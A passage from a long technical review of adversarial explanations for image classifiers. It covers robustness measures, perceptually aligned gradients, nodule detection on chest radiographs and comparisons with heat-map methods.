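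This pressure also favours visible features. Suppose a linear score with weights w has to differ by a fixed amount m between an image a with a nodule and an otherwise identical image b without one. Then w·(a − b) = m, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality ‖w‖ is at least m/‖a − b‖. The weights reach this minimum only when w is parallel to a − b, so the smallest possible gradient is a picture of the nodule. Real training sets contain thousands of images that differ in many ways, so the gradient is a less clean picture, but large differences between the classes still require smaller weights than faint ones.

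*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a related but stricter method, where the network's design strictly limits how fast its output can change. With a suitable training loss, the network's gradient points towards the nearest real example of another class, and following it produces convincing images.

The score can have a small gradient at the training image and still drop sharply a short distance away. ReLU, the usual activation function, makes this problem worse because its slope jumps from 0 to 1. Woods and colleagues replaced it with a version whose slope rises smoothly. They also combined the penalty with adversarial training, which searches for these drops and corrects them.

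### Measuring robustness

To compare networks, Woods and colleagues plot accuracy against the RMSE an attacker may use. The curve starts at the network's normal accuracy A and falls until the network does no better than a naive guesser, whose accuracy is N. The area between the curve and the guesser's line is the Accuracy-Robustness Area (ARA). If the curve falls roughly in a straight line and meets the guesser's at an RMSE of S, then

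ARA ≈ ½ S (A − N).

A ten-class network with 68.4% accuracy that stays above chance until S = 0.07 should have an ARA of about ½ × 0.07 × 0.584 = 0.0204, and the measured value was 0.0197. Woods and colleagues obtain the curve by testing random images until the network has classified 1,000 correctly, then finding the smallest perturbation that changes each of those answers. They count every image the network already misclassifies as needing a perturbation of zero.

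ARA has a drawback when some classes resemble each other. A network may learn to recognise vehicles very well and still confuse cars with trucks, so a small change will always be enough to swap the two labels. Woods and colleagues define a "better than random" (BTR) version, in which the attack has to push the probability of the correct class below 1/V, where V is the number of classes. With ten classes, the probability of "car" must fall below 10%, even if "truck" has already overtaken it. In a two-class problem, such as nodule or no nodule, the two measures are the same.

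### Four networks compared

Woods and colleagues trained many versions of one design, a ResNet-44, on CIFAR-10. They picked out four for comparison:

| Training | Accuracy | ARA | BTR ARA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.2% | 0.0013 | 0.0014 |
| Adversarial training | 87.4% | 0.0107 | 0.0153 |
| Gradient penalty and adversarial training | 68.4% | 0.0197 | 0.0450 |
| Gradient penalty only | 68.7% | 0.0151 | 0.0423 |

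By the triangle formula, an attack of about 0.003, less than one grey level, reduces the ordinary network to guessing. The network with both methods has the highest ARA but misclassifies nearly a third of unaltered pictures. It becomes more accurate than the other adversarially trained network once attacks exceed an RMSE of 0.01, a practically invisible change.

The explanations differed as the theory predicts. With a budget of 0.15, the ordinary network's explanations looked like static. Features began to appear with adversarial training alone, but the changes towards "car" and "cat" were hard to tell apart. Both networks trained with the gradient penalty produced clear features of the target class. For one picture, Woods and colleagues judged which network gave the most compelling explanation for each of the ten classes, and they chose the network trained with both methods for seven of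 them. They take this as a sign that BTR ARA measures the quality of explanations, but they were judging their own method on very few pictures. They recommend a proper study with other people.

The comparison doesn't isolate the gradient penalty, because the two networks that used it also had the smoother activation function and other adjustments. One adjustment was to apply the penalty, part of the time, to the difference between the correct class's score and that of its closest rival. Separate experiments that varied only the penalty's strength, ψ, are more informative. A mild penalty (ψ = 4) tripled the ARA to 0.0039 and left accuracy at 92.4%, so a network can gain some robustness without losing accuracy. At ψ = 220, accuracy was 84.5%, and many of the perturbations still looked like random noise. At ψ = 12,000, they looked like deliberate changes to the object, but accuracy had fallen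 to 56.5%. Switching to the smoother activation function at that strength raised accuracy to 78.0% but lowered the BTR ARA from 0.0347 to 0.0261. Readable explanations on CIFAR-10 therefore came with a large loss of accuracy, but better training methods can recover part of it.

On ImageNet, the ordinary network had 65.6% accuracy and an ARA of 0.0004. The most robust network, which combined the penalty with adversarial training, reached an ARA of 0.0053 at 42.2% accuracy, compared with a previous best ARA of 0.0022. Woods and colleagues found that explanations became simpler and more coherent as they strengthened the penalty further, but the network with the highest BTR ARA (0.0538) had only 22.0% accuracy. Some classes still gave odd results. When the target was "great white shark", the search mostly added water, because many of the shark photographs are mostly water and few other classes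 have such photographs. The resulting image shows little of what a shark looks like, but it can help reveal this problem in the training set.

Woods and colleagues also looked at the smallest perturbations that changed each CIFAR-10 network's answer. These were largely imperceptible for all four networks, except in the most extreme cases, where the network with both methods needed significant changes, such as a more pronounced car door. Robust training therefore makes the larger changes in an explanation search readable, but seldom the smallest ones.

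### Visible patterns from ordinary networks

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, dispute that ordinary networks lack visible features. They argue that a perturbation computed for one image mostly reflects the peculiarities of that image. To find out what a network associates with a class, they compute a single perturbation p that works on many images at once:

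maximise E[ P(the network labels x + p as t) ] subject to ‖p‖ ≤ 10,

where the average runs over a varied set of images x and ‖p‖ is Euclidean length. They draw 256 random ImageNet photographs, start from a further "seed" image, and follow the average gradient over small batches until the mean probability of the target reaches 80%. A refinement step then keeps the parts of p that strongly activate the network's later layers, multiplies them by five and removes the rest. The search resumes, with another refinement every 50 iterations up to 300.

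Recognisable shapes emerged for targets such as "nail" and "centipede", although the images contained no examples of the target class. The main results came from VGG-16, a standard network without robust training, and three other ordinary designs gave similar patterns. Different seeds produced different versions of the same object. When Jalwana and colleagues fed the patterns from one network into others, those networks also assigned them to the target class with high confidence.

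The result fits better with the view that ordinary networks use both visible and invisible patterns than with the idea that they use nothing a person could recognise. A perturbation made for one image can exploit any pattern that happens to work there, while one that has to work on hundreds of images must use what those images have in common. But the evidence is mainly selected pictures, and the refinement step discards weak regions, which favours compact shapes.

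The method could show a radiologist what a network generally associates with nodules, which might reveal that the network has learned the wrong thing. It couldn't explain why the network reported a nodule in one patient, since the perturbation is by design the same for every patient.

### Perceptually aligned gradients

Researchers now call the tendency of robust networks to produce recognisable changes "perceptually aligned gradients". Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect without adversarial training. They used randomised smoothing, which trains a network on noisy images and bases each answer on many noisy copies of the input. Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, trained networks directly to have aligned gradients and found that this made them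 significantly more robust.

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) offers an explanation for why robust networks yield visible features. Realistic images fill only a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. From a given radiograph, a few directions lead to other plausible radiographs (a slightly larger heart, a fainter nodule), and nearly all the rest lead to speckle. If a network's output changes along the plausible directions but hardly changes along the speckle directions, its gradient must lie mostly along the plausible ones and will therefore show recognizable features. The paper calls this selective resistance to change off-manifold robustness. Equal resistance to every change would not produce recognizable features in the gradient.

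A network can therefore be too robust. The paper compares each gradient with the direction in which the image would become more probable under the distribution of real images. On CIFAR-10, the similarity rose with robustness under three training methods, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. On reduced ImageNet pictures, excessively robust networks lost both accuracy and alignment. This seems to conflict with the finding of Woods and colleagues that explanations kept getting more coherent as accuracy fell to about 22%. But they judged coherence by eye, and a simple, bold image can look coherent without resembling a real photograph. The later result is encouraging for medicine because it suggests that the best explanations don't come from the least accurate networks.

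Most work from 2026 assumes the effect. *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks to measure distances between images, so that its explanations follow visible changes. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) reports a more sceptical result. It compares the main directions in which natural images vary with those in which the inputs that a network assigns to a class vary. For ordinary networks the overlap was about what chance would give, and for the most robust ones only slightly higher. So a robust network may produce a recognisable dog when the search starts from a photograph and still classify a vast range of unrecognisable inputs as dogs.

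### Whether medicine can afford the loss of accuracy

No hospital would exchange a network that is right 92% of the time for one that is right 68% of the time to get better pictures. But the loss of accuracy depends on how much robustness one asks for, the amount of data and the details of training. *Advancing diagnostic performance and clinical usability of neural networks via adversarial training* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2021) tested this on three kinds of medical image: 191,027 chest X-rays, 3,081 slices from MRI scans of the knee, and 6,691 patches from CT scans of lung tumours.

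Standard adversarial training significantly reduced performance on the MRI and CT images, as it had on photographs. The drop was smaller on the much larger X-ray collection. Han and colleagues traced part of the problem to batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network using the average and spread of the images it is processing. Altered images have different statistics from unaltered ones, so a single set of normalisation settings has to compromise between them. The remedy, dual batch normalisation, keeps one set for unaltered images and another for altered ones, while all the other weights stay shared. Training minimises the sum of the ordinary loss under the first set and the adversarial loss under the second.

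Han and colleagues found that, with this change, robust networks did not differ significantly from ordinary ones in sensitivity, specificity or the area under the ROC curve, a standard measure of how well scores separate sick from healthy patients. However, pneumonia detection was less accurate and less stable, perhaps because only 2.4% of the X-rays showed pneumonia. On 22,433 X-rays from another institution, the robust network performed about as well as the ordinary one overall, but was slightly worse at detecting an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and collapsed lung tissue.

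Six radiologists then rated heat maps of the loss gradient for 100 images of each kind. The scale ran from 0, for no connection with the disease, to 5, for a map that pointed to it clearly and unambiguously. The mean ratings were:

| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with dual batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray | 0.57 | 2.20 | 2.69 |
| MRI | 0.49 | 0.74 | 2.17 |
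| CT | 0.47 | 2.32 | 2.50 |

The improvement is large, and training on noisy images doesn't reproduce it. In a separate check on 100 X-rays, one radiologist rated the maps of networks trained with noisy images 1.14 and 1.35, depending on the strength of the noise, and those of an adversarially trained network 2.14. Even the best ratings are modest, since on the radiologists' scale 2 means a "doubtful" moderate correlation and 3 a definite but partial one. The ratings also measure plausibility, not faithfulness. The maps are relevant to adversarial explanations because the same gradient guides the search for an altered image, but the study's radiologists didn't rate any finished altered images.

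The equal accuracy also needs qualifying. Han and colleagues trained against changes of at most 0.005 per pixel, or a little over one grey level, whereas the most robust CIFAR-10 network withstood attacks many times that size. Dual batch normalisation also produces something close to two networks in one, which is accurate with the settings for unaltered images and resistant to attack with the settings for perturbed ones. Unless a clinic used the same settings for the diagnosis and the explanation, the explanation would describe a slightly different network from the one that made the diagnosis.

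The evidence for nodules is less encouraging. In *Learning Interpretable Features via Adversarially Robust Optimization*, Khakzar, Albarqouni and Navab (2019) trained a network on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They trained it normally at first, then continued with adversarial training, perturbing half of the images by up to 0.005 with the fast gradient sign method. To measure whether the network used the right part of the image, they compared its heat maps with boxes that mark the disease in 880 test images. Robust training improved the overlap for enlarged hearts, pneumonia and infiltration (a hazy patch in the lung), but made little difference for most other conditions and reduced the overlap for nodules.

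Khakzar and colleagues don't explain the exception. One possible reason is that a nodule is small and often faint, so it is closer than an enlarged heart to the patterns that robust training discourages. They also observed that larger perturbations during training narrowed the gradient to the image's most prominent feature, which on a chest X-ray is seldom a nodule. The gradients of their robust network still looked much clearer, so a gradient can look clear even when it highlights the wrong part of the image.

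Small data sets are a further difficulty. Han and colleagues needed nearly 200,000 X-rays to bring the loss of accuracy close to zero, and the Japanese nodule collection has 247. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training can raise accuracy when training images are scarce, because the perturbed copies act as extra data, but the benefit was clearest for handwritten digits and weaker for photographs. On the small MRI and CT collections, adversarial training lowered accuracy.

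Robustness may also weaken privacy. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) studies attacks that use a network's gradients to reconstruct the kind of images it was trained on. More robust networks generally had gradients with more recognisable structure, and their robustness predicted how much the attacks could recover. If a network is trained on patients' scans, the robustness that makes its explanations readable could therefore also help an outsider reconstruct private images.

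## Nodule detection in chest radiographs

Woods and colleagues tried adversarial explanations on only 247 chest radiographs, using a handful of altered images and a network that missed about a third of the nodules. They published the work in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in November 2019, and their longer preprint describes the radiograph experiments in detail.

### The radiographs

The films come from the Japanese Society of Radiological Technology (JSRT) collection, which Shiraishi, Katsuragawa and colleagues introduced in *Development of a Digital Image Database for Chest Radiographs* (2000). CT scans confirmed the nodules on 154 of the films, and the other 93 show none. Each digitised film has 2048 × 2048 pixels, each 0.175 mm wide.

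Many of the nodules are hard to see. *The detection of lung cancer using massive artificial neural network*, which uses the same films, lists 25 nodules in the collection as extremely subtle, 29 as very subtle, 50 as subtle, 38 as relatively obvious and 12 as obvious. *Exploring the effect of context and expertise on attention*, a study of how radiologists look at images, used 62 of the nodule films and reports nodule diameters of 8 to 37 mm, with a mean of 19 mm. Some of these nodules lie behind the heart.

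A nodule's grade affects how an explanation should be read. If a radiologist can barely see a nodule, erasing it will barely change how the film looks, even when the network relies only on the nodule. An obvious change to a film with an extremely subtle nodule must therefore do more than remove the nodule. Woods and colleagues do not give the grades of the nodules in their pictures.

### The network and its training patches

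The network is closely related to the ResNet-44 used for CIFAR-10. It takes a 256 × 256 pixel patch, applies 9 × 9 pixel filters and averages the results over 8 × 8 blocks. This leaves a grid of 32 × 32 positions, the same size as a CIFAR-10 picture, and each position covers 1.4 mm of the chest. An average nodule is about 14 positions wide, and the smallest is less than six.

Woods and colleagues centred each training patch on a point inside the nodule if the film had one, and chose the patch at random if it did not. A random patch may show a shoulder, the abdomen or the empty margin of the film, where there are no lung nodules, so the network could avoid many errors just by distinguishing lung from everything else. It could also learn to respond to any roundish object in the middle of a patch. Woods and colleagues do not report a test for either shortcut.

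Because they had so few films, they varied the training patches heavily, rotating them by up to 45 degrees, shearing them by up to 30 degrees and rescaling them by a factor between 0.61 and 1.65. At those scales a 19 mm nodule can look 12 to 31 mm wide, which discourages the network from relying on true size. They also adjusted every image to the same average brightness and contrast, because these varied widely between scans. With this adjustment, a very bright or dark object in one corner weakens the contrast of everything else. To make the network robust to this, they filled a random square of each training patch, up to 64 pixels on a side, with black or white.

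The "nodule" class combines 100 malignant and 54 benign nodules. An explanation from this network can therefore address why it detected a nodule, but not whether it treated any feature of the nodule as a sign of cancer.

### What 66% sensitivity means

Under the rule of five points per film and a margin of 2.5 cm (143 pixels), the network found 66% of the nodules.

The rule is lenient. Five circles with a radius of 2.5 cm cover up to 98 square centimetres, which is about 8% of the film and a much larger share of the lungs. An average nodule has a radius of about 9.5 mm, so a point can lie 15 mm outside its edge and still count as a hit. The rule also doesn't penalize false alarms, and the program marks five points on every film, even a healthy one.

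The 66% figure is also imprecise. In their retraining experiment, Woods and colleagues trained on 199 films and tested on 48. If the 66% comes from a similar split, the test set contained about 30 nodules and the network found about 20 of them. The 95% confidence interval would then be about 49% to 81%.

The network scores patches, but the program reports points. Woods and colleagues do not explain how the program converts patch scores to points, though it presumably picks the places with the highest scores. An altered patch can help explain why the original patch scored high, but not why that place ranked above the others on the film, which also depends on their scores.

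### Three altered patches

The first of the three altered patches comes from the ordinary network, which had 66% sensitivity. Woods and colleagues used their Algorithm 1 to find a small perturbation that completely changed the network's output. The altered patch looks identical to the original. When amplified enough to see, the perturbation is scattered noise that does not match the regions two heat-map methods marked on the same patch.

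We can infer from this picture that the patch lies very close to the decision boundary, and that a radiologist would have no warning if the network's output flipped. The network may still have used the nodule to classify the patch. As in the earlier example with weights spread over 65,536 pixels, the smallest change alters every pixel that has any influence, and the thousands under the nodule may be among them without standing out. The noise doesn't explain why the network misses a third of the nodules, because a network that detected all of them could be equally fragile.

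The second picture comes from a more robust network. The search again lowered the "nodule" score, but the change to the image was concentrated rather than scattered. Its RMSE was much greater, although the score fell less. This network's score was therefore harder to lower, and a person could locate the change that lowered it.

If such a change fades the nodule, that is good evidence that the network's score for that patch depends on how the nodule looks. It is weaker evidence that the network responds only to nodules, because the nodule covers the centre of every positive training patch, and a network that responded to anything bright in the middle would produce much the same picture. Running the search on patches with a rib crossing or a blood vessel at the centre would help to distinguish these two kinds of network. If the network gave such a patch a high score and the search removed the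 rib crossing or vessel, the network would be responding to more than nodules.

In the third picture, the search used the same robust network to raise the "nodule" score, and the result emphasises the nodule. This shows what the network would count as a better example, such as one with a brighter centre or a sharper edge. A doctor could compare it with what makes a nodule more conspicuous to a person. However, the third picture does not independently confirm the second. If the score were linear, the best change for raising it would be the exact negative of the best change for lowering it, so searching for both would add no information. Only differences beyond the reversal of light and dark add information, by showing where the network is not linear.

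Woods and colleagues give neither sensitivity nor ARA for the network behind the two readable pictures, and in one caption they call its training a "preliminary technique". The 66% is for the network that produced noise. On CIFAR-10 the clearest explanations came from networks that had lost a quarter of their accuracy, so the robust radiograph network quite possibly found fewer nodules than the ordinary one. Without its sensitivity, readers cannot weigh the better pictures against any loss in detection.

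They also judged the location of the changes only by eye, although the JSRT collection includes the position of every nodule. They could have measured the share of the squared perturbation that falls on the nodule. An average nodule fills about 14% of a patch, so a change spread evenly would score about 14%, and a change confined to the nodule would score 100%. The average score over all the test films would show whether the second picture is typical. There is reason to doubt that it is, because Khakzar and colleagues used heat maps to measure location on a much larger collection and found that robust training reduced the overlap with nodules.

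### Retraining with a person's judgements

An altered image can also be used for training. If the network changes its answer but a person thinks the image still shows the same thing, the network has made a mistake that someone can correct. Woods and colleagues built a small program for this. It alters a training image until a wrong class leads every other class by 50 percentage points (75% to 25% in a two-class problem), then asks a person whether the image is unchanged, no longer belongs to its original class, or leaves them unsure. Images the person marks "unchanged" go into the training set under their original labels, and a new network trains on the enlarged set.

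This resembles adversarial training, except that a person checks the labels. Adversarial training has to keep its perturbations small because it assumes that the correct label stays the same. When a person checks the labels, the perturbations can be large enough to turn a nodule into clear lung, because the person will discard the images where that has happened.

One annotator judged 150 altered training radiographs and marked 46 of them "unchanged". Adding these 46 enlarged the training set of 199 by 23%. As a control, Woods and colleagues also trained a network with 46 images drawn at random from all 150.

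| Training set | ARA on 48 test images |
|---|---|
| Original images only | 0.00057 |
| With 46 images marked "unchanged" | 0.00095 |
| With 46 images chosen at random | 0.00049 |

The judgements clearly mattered more than the number of images, but the control was weak. About 14 of its 46 images would by chance have been ones the annotator marked "unchanged", and the other 32 or so were images that the annotator thought had changed or couldn't decide about. If those images kept their original labels, as seems likely, many of the labels were wrong or doubtful. The comparison therefore shows that careful labels are better than careless ones, but not that a person's judgements are better than ordinary adversarial training, which takes no annotator time and which Woods and colleagues did not include here.

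They warn that calculation noise may have inflated the gain, because the ARA was calculated from only 48 images. Their CIFAR-10 values each used 1,000 correctly classified images and still varied by about 0.0001 between similar training runs. If the radiograph networks varied by the same amount, the gain of 0.00038 would probably be real, but the small drop for the random images would not be meaningful. With so few test images, the variation could easily be greater.

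The gain is also small in absolute terms. Suppose the network's accuracy is 40 percentage points above guessing. By the triangle formula, the attack needed to reduce it to guessing then grows from an RMSE of about 0.003 to about 0.005, or from just under one grey level to just over one. The minimal changes for such a network would still be mostly invisible. The same procedure did less on CIFAR-10, where adding 448 images made virtually no difference and adding 1,331 raised the ARA by about 3%. Woods and colleagues suggest that small data sets stand to gain the most, which is plausible, since adding 46 images to 199 is a much larger proportional increase than adding 1,331 to 50,000.

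On CIFAR-10, the first annotator marked 448 of 730 images (61%) "unchanged", but on the radiographs the share was only 31%. If the alterations had been as invisible as those of the ordinary network, nearly every radiograph should have been marked unchanged. Either a more robust network had visibly altered the nodules, or the annotator often couldn't tell whether a nodule was there. Woods and colleagues don't break down the other 104 answers, so we can't tell which.

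The second possibility is serious because Woods and Chen, who worked in a department of electrical and computer engineering, made the annotations themselves. Even on everyday objects, the two CIFAR-10 annotators gave the same answer for only 72 of 106 shared images. A single engineer's opinion on a subtle nodule is likely to be even less reliable.

No radiologist judged the altered images as explanations either. The JSRT films would suit such a test, because researchers already use them to study human readers. In the eye-tracking study *Microsaccade Dynamics Enhance Nodule Detection and Discriminate Reader Expertise Levels*, nine people without radiology training, 11 residents and six attending radiologists viewed 148 of the nodule films. The study then grouped these readers by reading accuracy, because years of training and rank do not always match skill. Grouping readers this way in a test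 of adversarial explanations could show whether skilled readers interpret an altered film differently from less skilled ones.

### How detectors have advanced

NODE21, a public benchmark released for a 2021 competition in nodule detection, has 4,882 chest radiographs, nearly twenty times as many as the JSRT collection. *An Efficient and Robust Method for Chest X-Ray Rib Suppression* (2023) reports results on this benchmark for a Mask R-CNN, a standard network for finding and outlining objects. Trained on 70% of the images and tested on the rest, the network found 372 nodules, missed 48 and made 1,273 false marks. Its sensitivity was 89%, with fewer than one false mark per film, whereas the program of Woods and colleagues found 66% of nodules with five guesses on every film. The gap is wide, but the two figures don't measure progress exactly because the test films and the rules for a hit differ.

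Detectors do much worse on films from a source they have not seen. *NoduLoCC2026* (Mustafic, Benhabiles and colleagues, 2026) describes an international contest that used all 247 JSRT films as its test set. The teams trained on images from two American collections, ChestX-ray14 and LIDC-IDRI (mostly CT scans, with some radiographs). Only five of the twenty teams submitted a working approach, and their designs ranged from convolutional networks to large models that also process text. The best balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on films with a nodule and on films without) was 0.72, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

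Locating the nodule was harder. The best entry marked the correct number of nodules on 53% of the films with nodules, and its marks were a median of 12.83 mm from the true position. A mark at that distance would count as a hit under the 2.5 cm rule, but it would lie just outside a nodule of average size. These 26-year-old films are therefore still a hard test for networks trained on other data.

The contest also provides realistic test cases for explanation methods. One team trained its classifier on 113 films with nodules, all from LIDC-IDRI, and 15,705 films without, all from ChestX-ray14. A network could classify all of these films correctly by recognising which collection each came from, without detecting any nodules. Another team's software accidentally normalised some images twice, depending on their original size. Mustafic and colleagues note that this created a difference in brightness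 values that correlated with the class labels.

A shortcut of this kind has no location, so a heat map would have no particular region to mark. An adversarial explanation might reveal it as a uniform shift in brightness or contrast across the film, if the search can alter every pixel. Checking the position of five nominated points would probably not reveal the shortcut.

### Later explanations of medical classifiers

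Work on radiographs after 2019 has come closer to the missing test with radiologists. In *The Effect of Counterfactuals on Reading Chest X-rays* (2023), two radiologists assessed 240 predictions on images from ChestX-ray14. They saw each prediction twice, once with a traditional heat map and once with an animation in which the feature behind the prediction gradually turned into something benign. Each time, they used a five-point scale to rate their confidence that the prediction was correct. The predictions covered six findings, including "mass" (a growth wider than 3 cm) but not nodules. The animation did not come from the classifier alone, because an autoencoder, a second network that compresses and rebuilds images, kept the changes realistic. The same design would be easy to use with altered nodule films, but it measures how explanations affect confidence, which is closer to plausibility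 than to faithfulness.

Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, avoid a second network altogether. They start from an image that the classifier regards as healthy and ask what would make it report disease. Their method needs a reference set of images that the classifier has labelled diseased. For each of these, they first find a minimal set of pixels that is enough to keep the diseased label when a blank value covers all the others. The program then goes through the following steps:

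1. Find the reference image closest to the healthy one, measured by Euclidean distance.
2. Collect the pixel values in that image's minimal set.
3. Place a small rectangle on the healthy image, at the position of the minimal set or wherever a clinician chooses.
4. Move the pixels inside the rectangle towards the collected values, one step at a time, and run the classifier after every step.
5. If the label hasn't changed by the time the image reaches a distance limit, try a larger rectangle.

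An optional last step smooths the edges. Kelly and colleagues tested the method on 560 brain MRI slices and 277 pictures of skin lesions, using existing classifiers without retraining them. They report that the method changed the classifiers' predictions while keeping the images closer to the originals than methods based on image generators did.

In nodule detection, the method would be most useful when the network misses a nodule. Kelly and colleagues give the example of a brain scan with a tumour that the classifier missed, where the method finds an approximately minimal change that produces the label "tumour". A radiologist could likewise place the rectangle on a missed nodule and find out how much more contrast would have led the network to detect it. If a change that looked nothing like a nodule flipped the label, it would expose the kind of fault in the network that Kelly and colleagues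 intend the method to reveal.

The location of the change is less informative here than in the images produced by Woods and colleagues, whose search could alter any pixel. When their changes were concentrated in one area, that was a finding about the network. In this case the program or the clinician chooses the location beforehand, so the result shows only that a change there was enough to alter the network's output.

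Synthetic nodules could supply a stricter test than either approach has had. *Image Synthesis with Disentangled Attributes for Chest X-Ray Nodule Augmentation and Detection* (2022) describes a program that adds artificial nodules to radiographs in three stages: generating a shape, setting its size and filling in the texture. The program is meant to provide more training examples, especially of nodules that detectors tend to miss, and NODE21 likewise compares image generators by how much they improve detection. But if someone inserts a nodule into a healthy radiograph and the detector's answer switches to "nodule", the inserted pixels must have caused the switch. An adversarial search on the altered radiograph should then remove roughly those pixels, and any change elsewhere would show how far the explanation differs from the known cause.

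## Comparison with heat maps

Woods and colleagues compared the scattered perturbation for their first nodule patch with heat maps of the same patch from two methods, LIME and Grad-CAM, and concluded that the heat maps were unreliable. To judge that conclusion, readers need to know how these methods work and what a mark on each kind of map means.

### How four methods produce a heat map

The simplest heat map is a gradient map, in which each pixel's brightness shows the absolute value of the derivative of the class score z with respect to that pixel. For a linear score, the map shows the size of each weight, which is the same pattern, apart from sign, as the smallest L2 perturbation. For a deep network, the map resembles only the first step of an adversarial search.

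The gradient can be zero at a pixel that matters a great deal. Suppose the "nodule" score rises with the brightness of a spot at a rate of 4 until the brightness reaches 0.5, then stays at 2. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, although the spot supplies the whole score. Integrated gradients, the usual remedy, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image x̄, often plain black, to the real image x:

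IGₖ = (xₖ − x̄ₖ) × ∫₀¹ ∂z(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂xₖ dα.

In the example, the slope is 4 for five-eighths of the way and 0 after that, so the average is 2.5 and the spot receives 0.8 × 2.5 = 2, its full contribution. In practice, a sum over points along the line replaces the integral. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) used 100 points in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*. The values for all pixels add up to the difference in score between the image and the baseline, so each value is a pixel's contribution relative to that baseline. A pixel that equals the baseline always gets zero. With a black baseline, the dark lung around a nodule therefore gets almost nothing, even if the network depends on the contrast between nodule and lung.

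Grad-CAM looks for evidence in a late layer of the network, where the values represent more complex patterns than single pixels:

1. Run the network and keep the feature maps A¹, A², … of the last convolutional layer. Each is a small grid that records how strongly one learned pattern occurs at each position.
2. Compute the gradient of the chosen class's score with respect to every value in these grids.
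3. Average the gradient over the Z positions of each grid to get one weight per pattern, wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂z/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
4. Add up the feature maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative totals to zero.
5. Enlarge the result to the size of the image.

If one pattern has a value of 5 at the nodule and a weight of 0.4, and another has a value of 5 at a rib and a weight of −0.2, the nodule gets 2 and the rib gets −1, which Grad-CAM changes to 0. Grad-CAM therefore marks regions containing patterns that count towards the chosen class. The resulting map is coarse. The radiograph network starts with a 32 × 32 grid. If it halves the grid's width and height twice, as a standard ResNet-44 does, the last feature maps have 8 × 8 positions, each 5.6 mm wide, and the smallest nodules in the collection span only about one and a half positions.

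LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients. It divides the image into superpixels, which are groups of similar neighbouring pixels, and makes many copies of the image, hiding a random selection of superpixels in each. The network classifies every copy, and LIME fits a linear formula to the results:

p ≈ β₀ + Σᵢ βᵢmᵢ,

where p is the class probability and mᵢ is 1 if superpixel i is visible and 0 if it is not. If β is 0.4 for the superpixel over the nodule, hiding it lowers the probability of "nodule" by about 40 percentage points. LIME thus shows which regions have to be visible for the network to give its answer. An image with holes in it is also unlike most training images, so the network may respond to the holes. (The black and white squares in its training patches should have prepared the nodule network for this.)

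### The overlap argument

Woods and colleagues reasoned that if a heat map reliably explains a decision, an adversarial change should fall mainly on the regions the map marks. On the nodule patch, LIME marked superpixels that made no intuitive sense to them. Grad-CAM marked the high-contrast edges of the nodule, which looked like a reasonable basis for the decision. Because the adversarial change matched neither map, they concluded that neither method reliably represents the main factors behind the output. They attributed this to both methods using a linear approximation of a highly nonlinear network.

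This conclusion does not follow, because a correct heat map could fail the test even if the network were linear. In the patch where 400 nodule pixels have weights of 0.1 and the other 65,136 pixels have weights of size 0.01, the small weights could be positive and negative in equal numbers, mixed in a fine speckle. The smallest L2 change is proportional to the weights, so 62% of the squared change falls outside the nodule. But if LIME hides a piece of even background by filling it with a different grey, the positive and negative weights cancel and the score stays the same, so LIME would mark only the nodule. Neither result involves any approximation error. They differ because the speckled weights have almost no effect on a smooth image but a large effect when every pixel can be adjusted separately.

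The kind of network also matters, since no heat map that marks a distinct region can match the speckle from an ordinary network. But speckle doesn't explain every mismatch, because Woods and colleagues also report mismatches on a robust ImageNet network, whose changes were readable. One involved a tightly cropped picture of a Cairn terrier, which the network labelled "lighter", apparently because of patterns in the clothing behind the dog.

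In the ImageNet pictures, however, the search added evidence for a class, while Grad-CAM marks evidence that is already present. For one picture of a truck, Woods and colleagues inferred that the lack of a clear gap between the cab and the trailer had kept the network from answering "trailer truck". Grad-CAM cannot mark a gap that is missing from the picture. Some disagreement between the two methods is therefore likely even if both are accurate.

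The evidence from radiographs is also very limited, since Woods and colleagues showed one patch and judged the overlap by eye. They could have calculated the share of the squared perturbation that fell on the nodule, and the same measure would work equally well for the regions a heat map marks. Calculating it for every test film, with both an ordinary and a robust network, would have shown how much of the mismatch came from the heat maps.

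The criticism that heat maps rely on linear approximation applies partly to adversarial examples too, because each step of an adversarial search uses a gradient. The search recomputes the gradient as the image changes, so it can follow a curved decision boundary. This is an advantage over Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient at a single image. However, integrated gradients also uses many gradients, and LIME tests large changes by hiding whole regions.

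### The cat and the truck

The CIFAR-10 experiments are stronger evidence for adversarial explanations. Grad-CAM gave mostly the same map for "cat" and "truck" on the picture of a cat that Woods and colleagues altered towards both classes, even with their most robust network. A person looking at the two maps would learn where the evidence was but not why the network scored one class higher than the other.

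The adversarial explanations differed greatly. Raising the probability of "cat" made the animal's body blacker and almost removed its face. Raising the probability of "truck" added a truck but preserved the corners of the picture, including a high-contrast corner at the upper right that resembled the division between a trailer and the sky. Woods and colleagues infer that the cat happened to be framed like many of the trucks in the training photographs, and that the network could not recognise the face as a cat's, perhaps because it was too small.

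Two similar Grad-CAM maps can both be right, since one region can contain evidence for both classes. The last feature maps of a standard ResNet-44 have only 8 × 8 positions for a picture of 32 × 32 pixels, so the Grad-CAM maps have little room to differ. A fairer comparison would apply Grad-CAM to the difference between the "cat" and "truck" scores. The calculation is linear until it sets negative values to zero, so this would subtract the "truck" map from the "cat" map before that step and cancel whatever they share. The result would show where the evidence favours "cat", but not what that evidence looks like.

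An altered image contains more detail than a heat map, and that detail also makes it easier to misread. Woods and colleagues annotated these images by hand, and their explanation of the missing face is a guess. LIME's approach could help check that guess. If the face counted against "cat", covering it in the original picture should raise the probability of "cat".

### Heat maps that change while the answer stays the same

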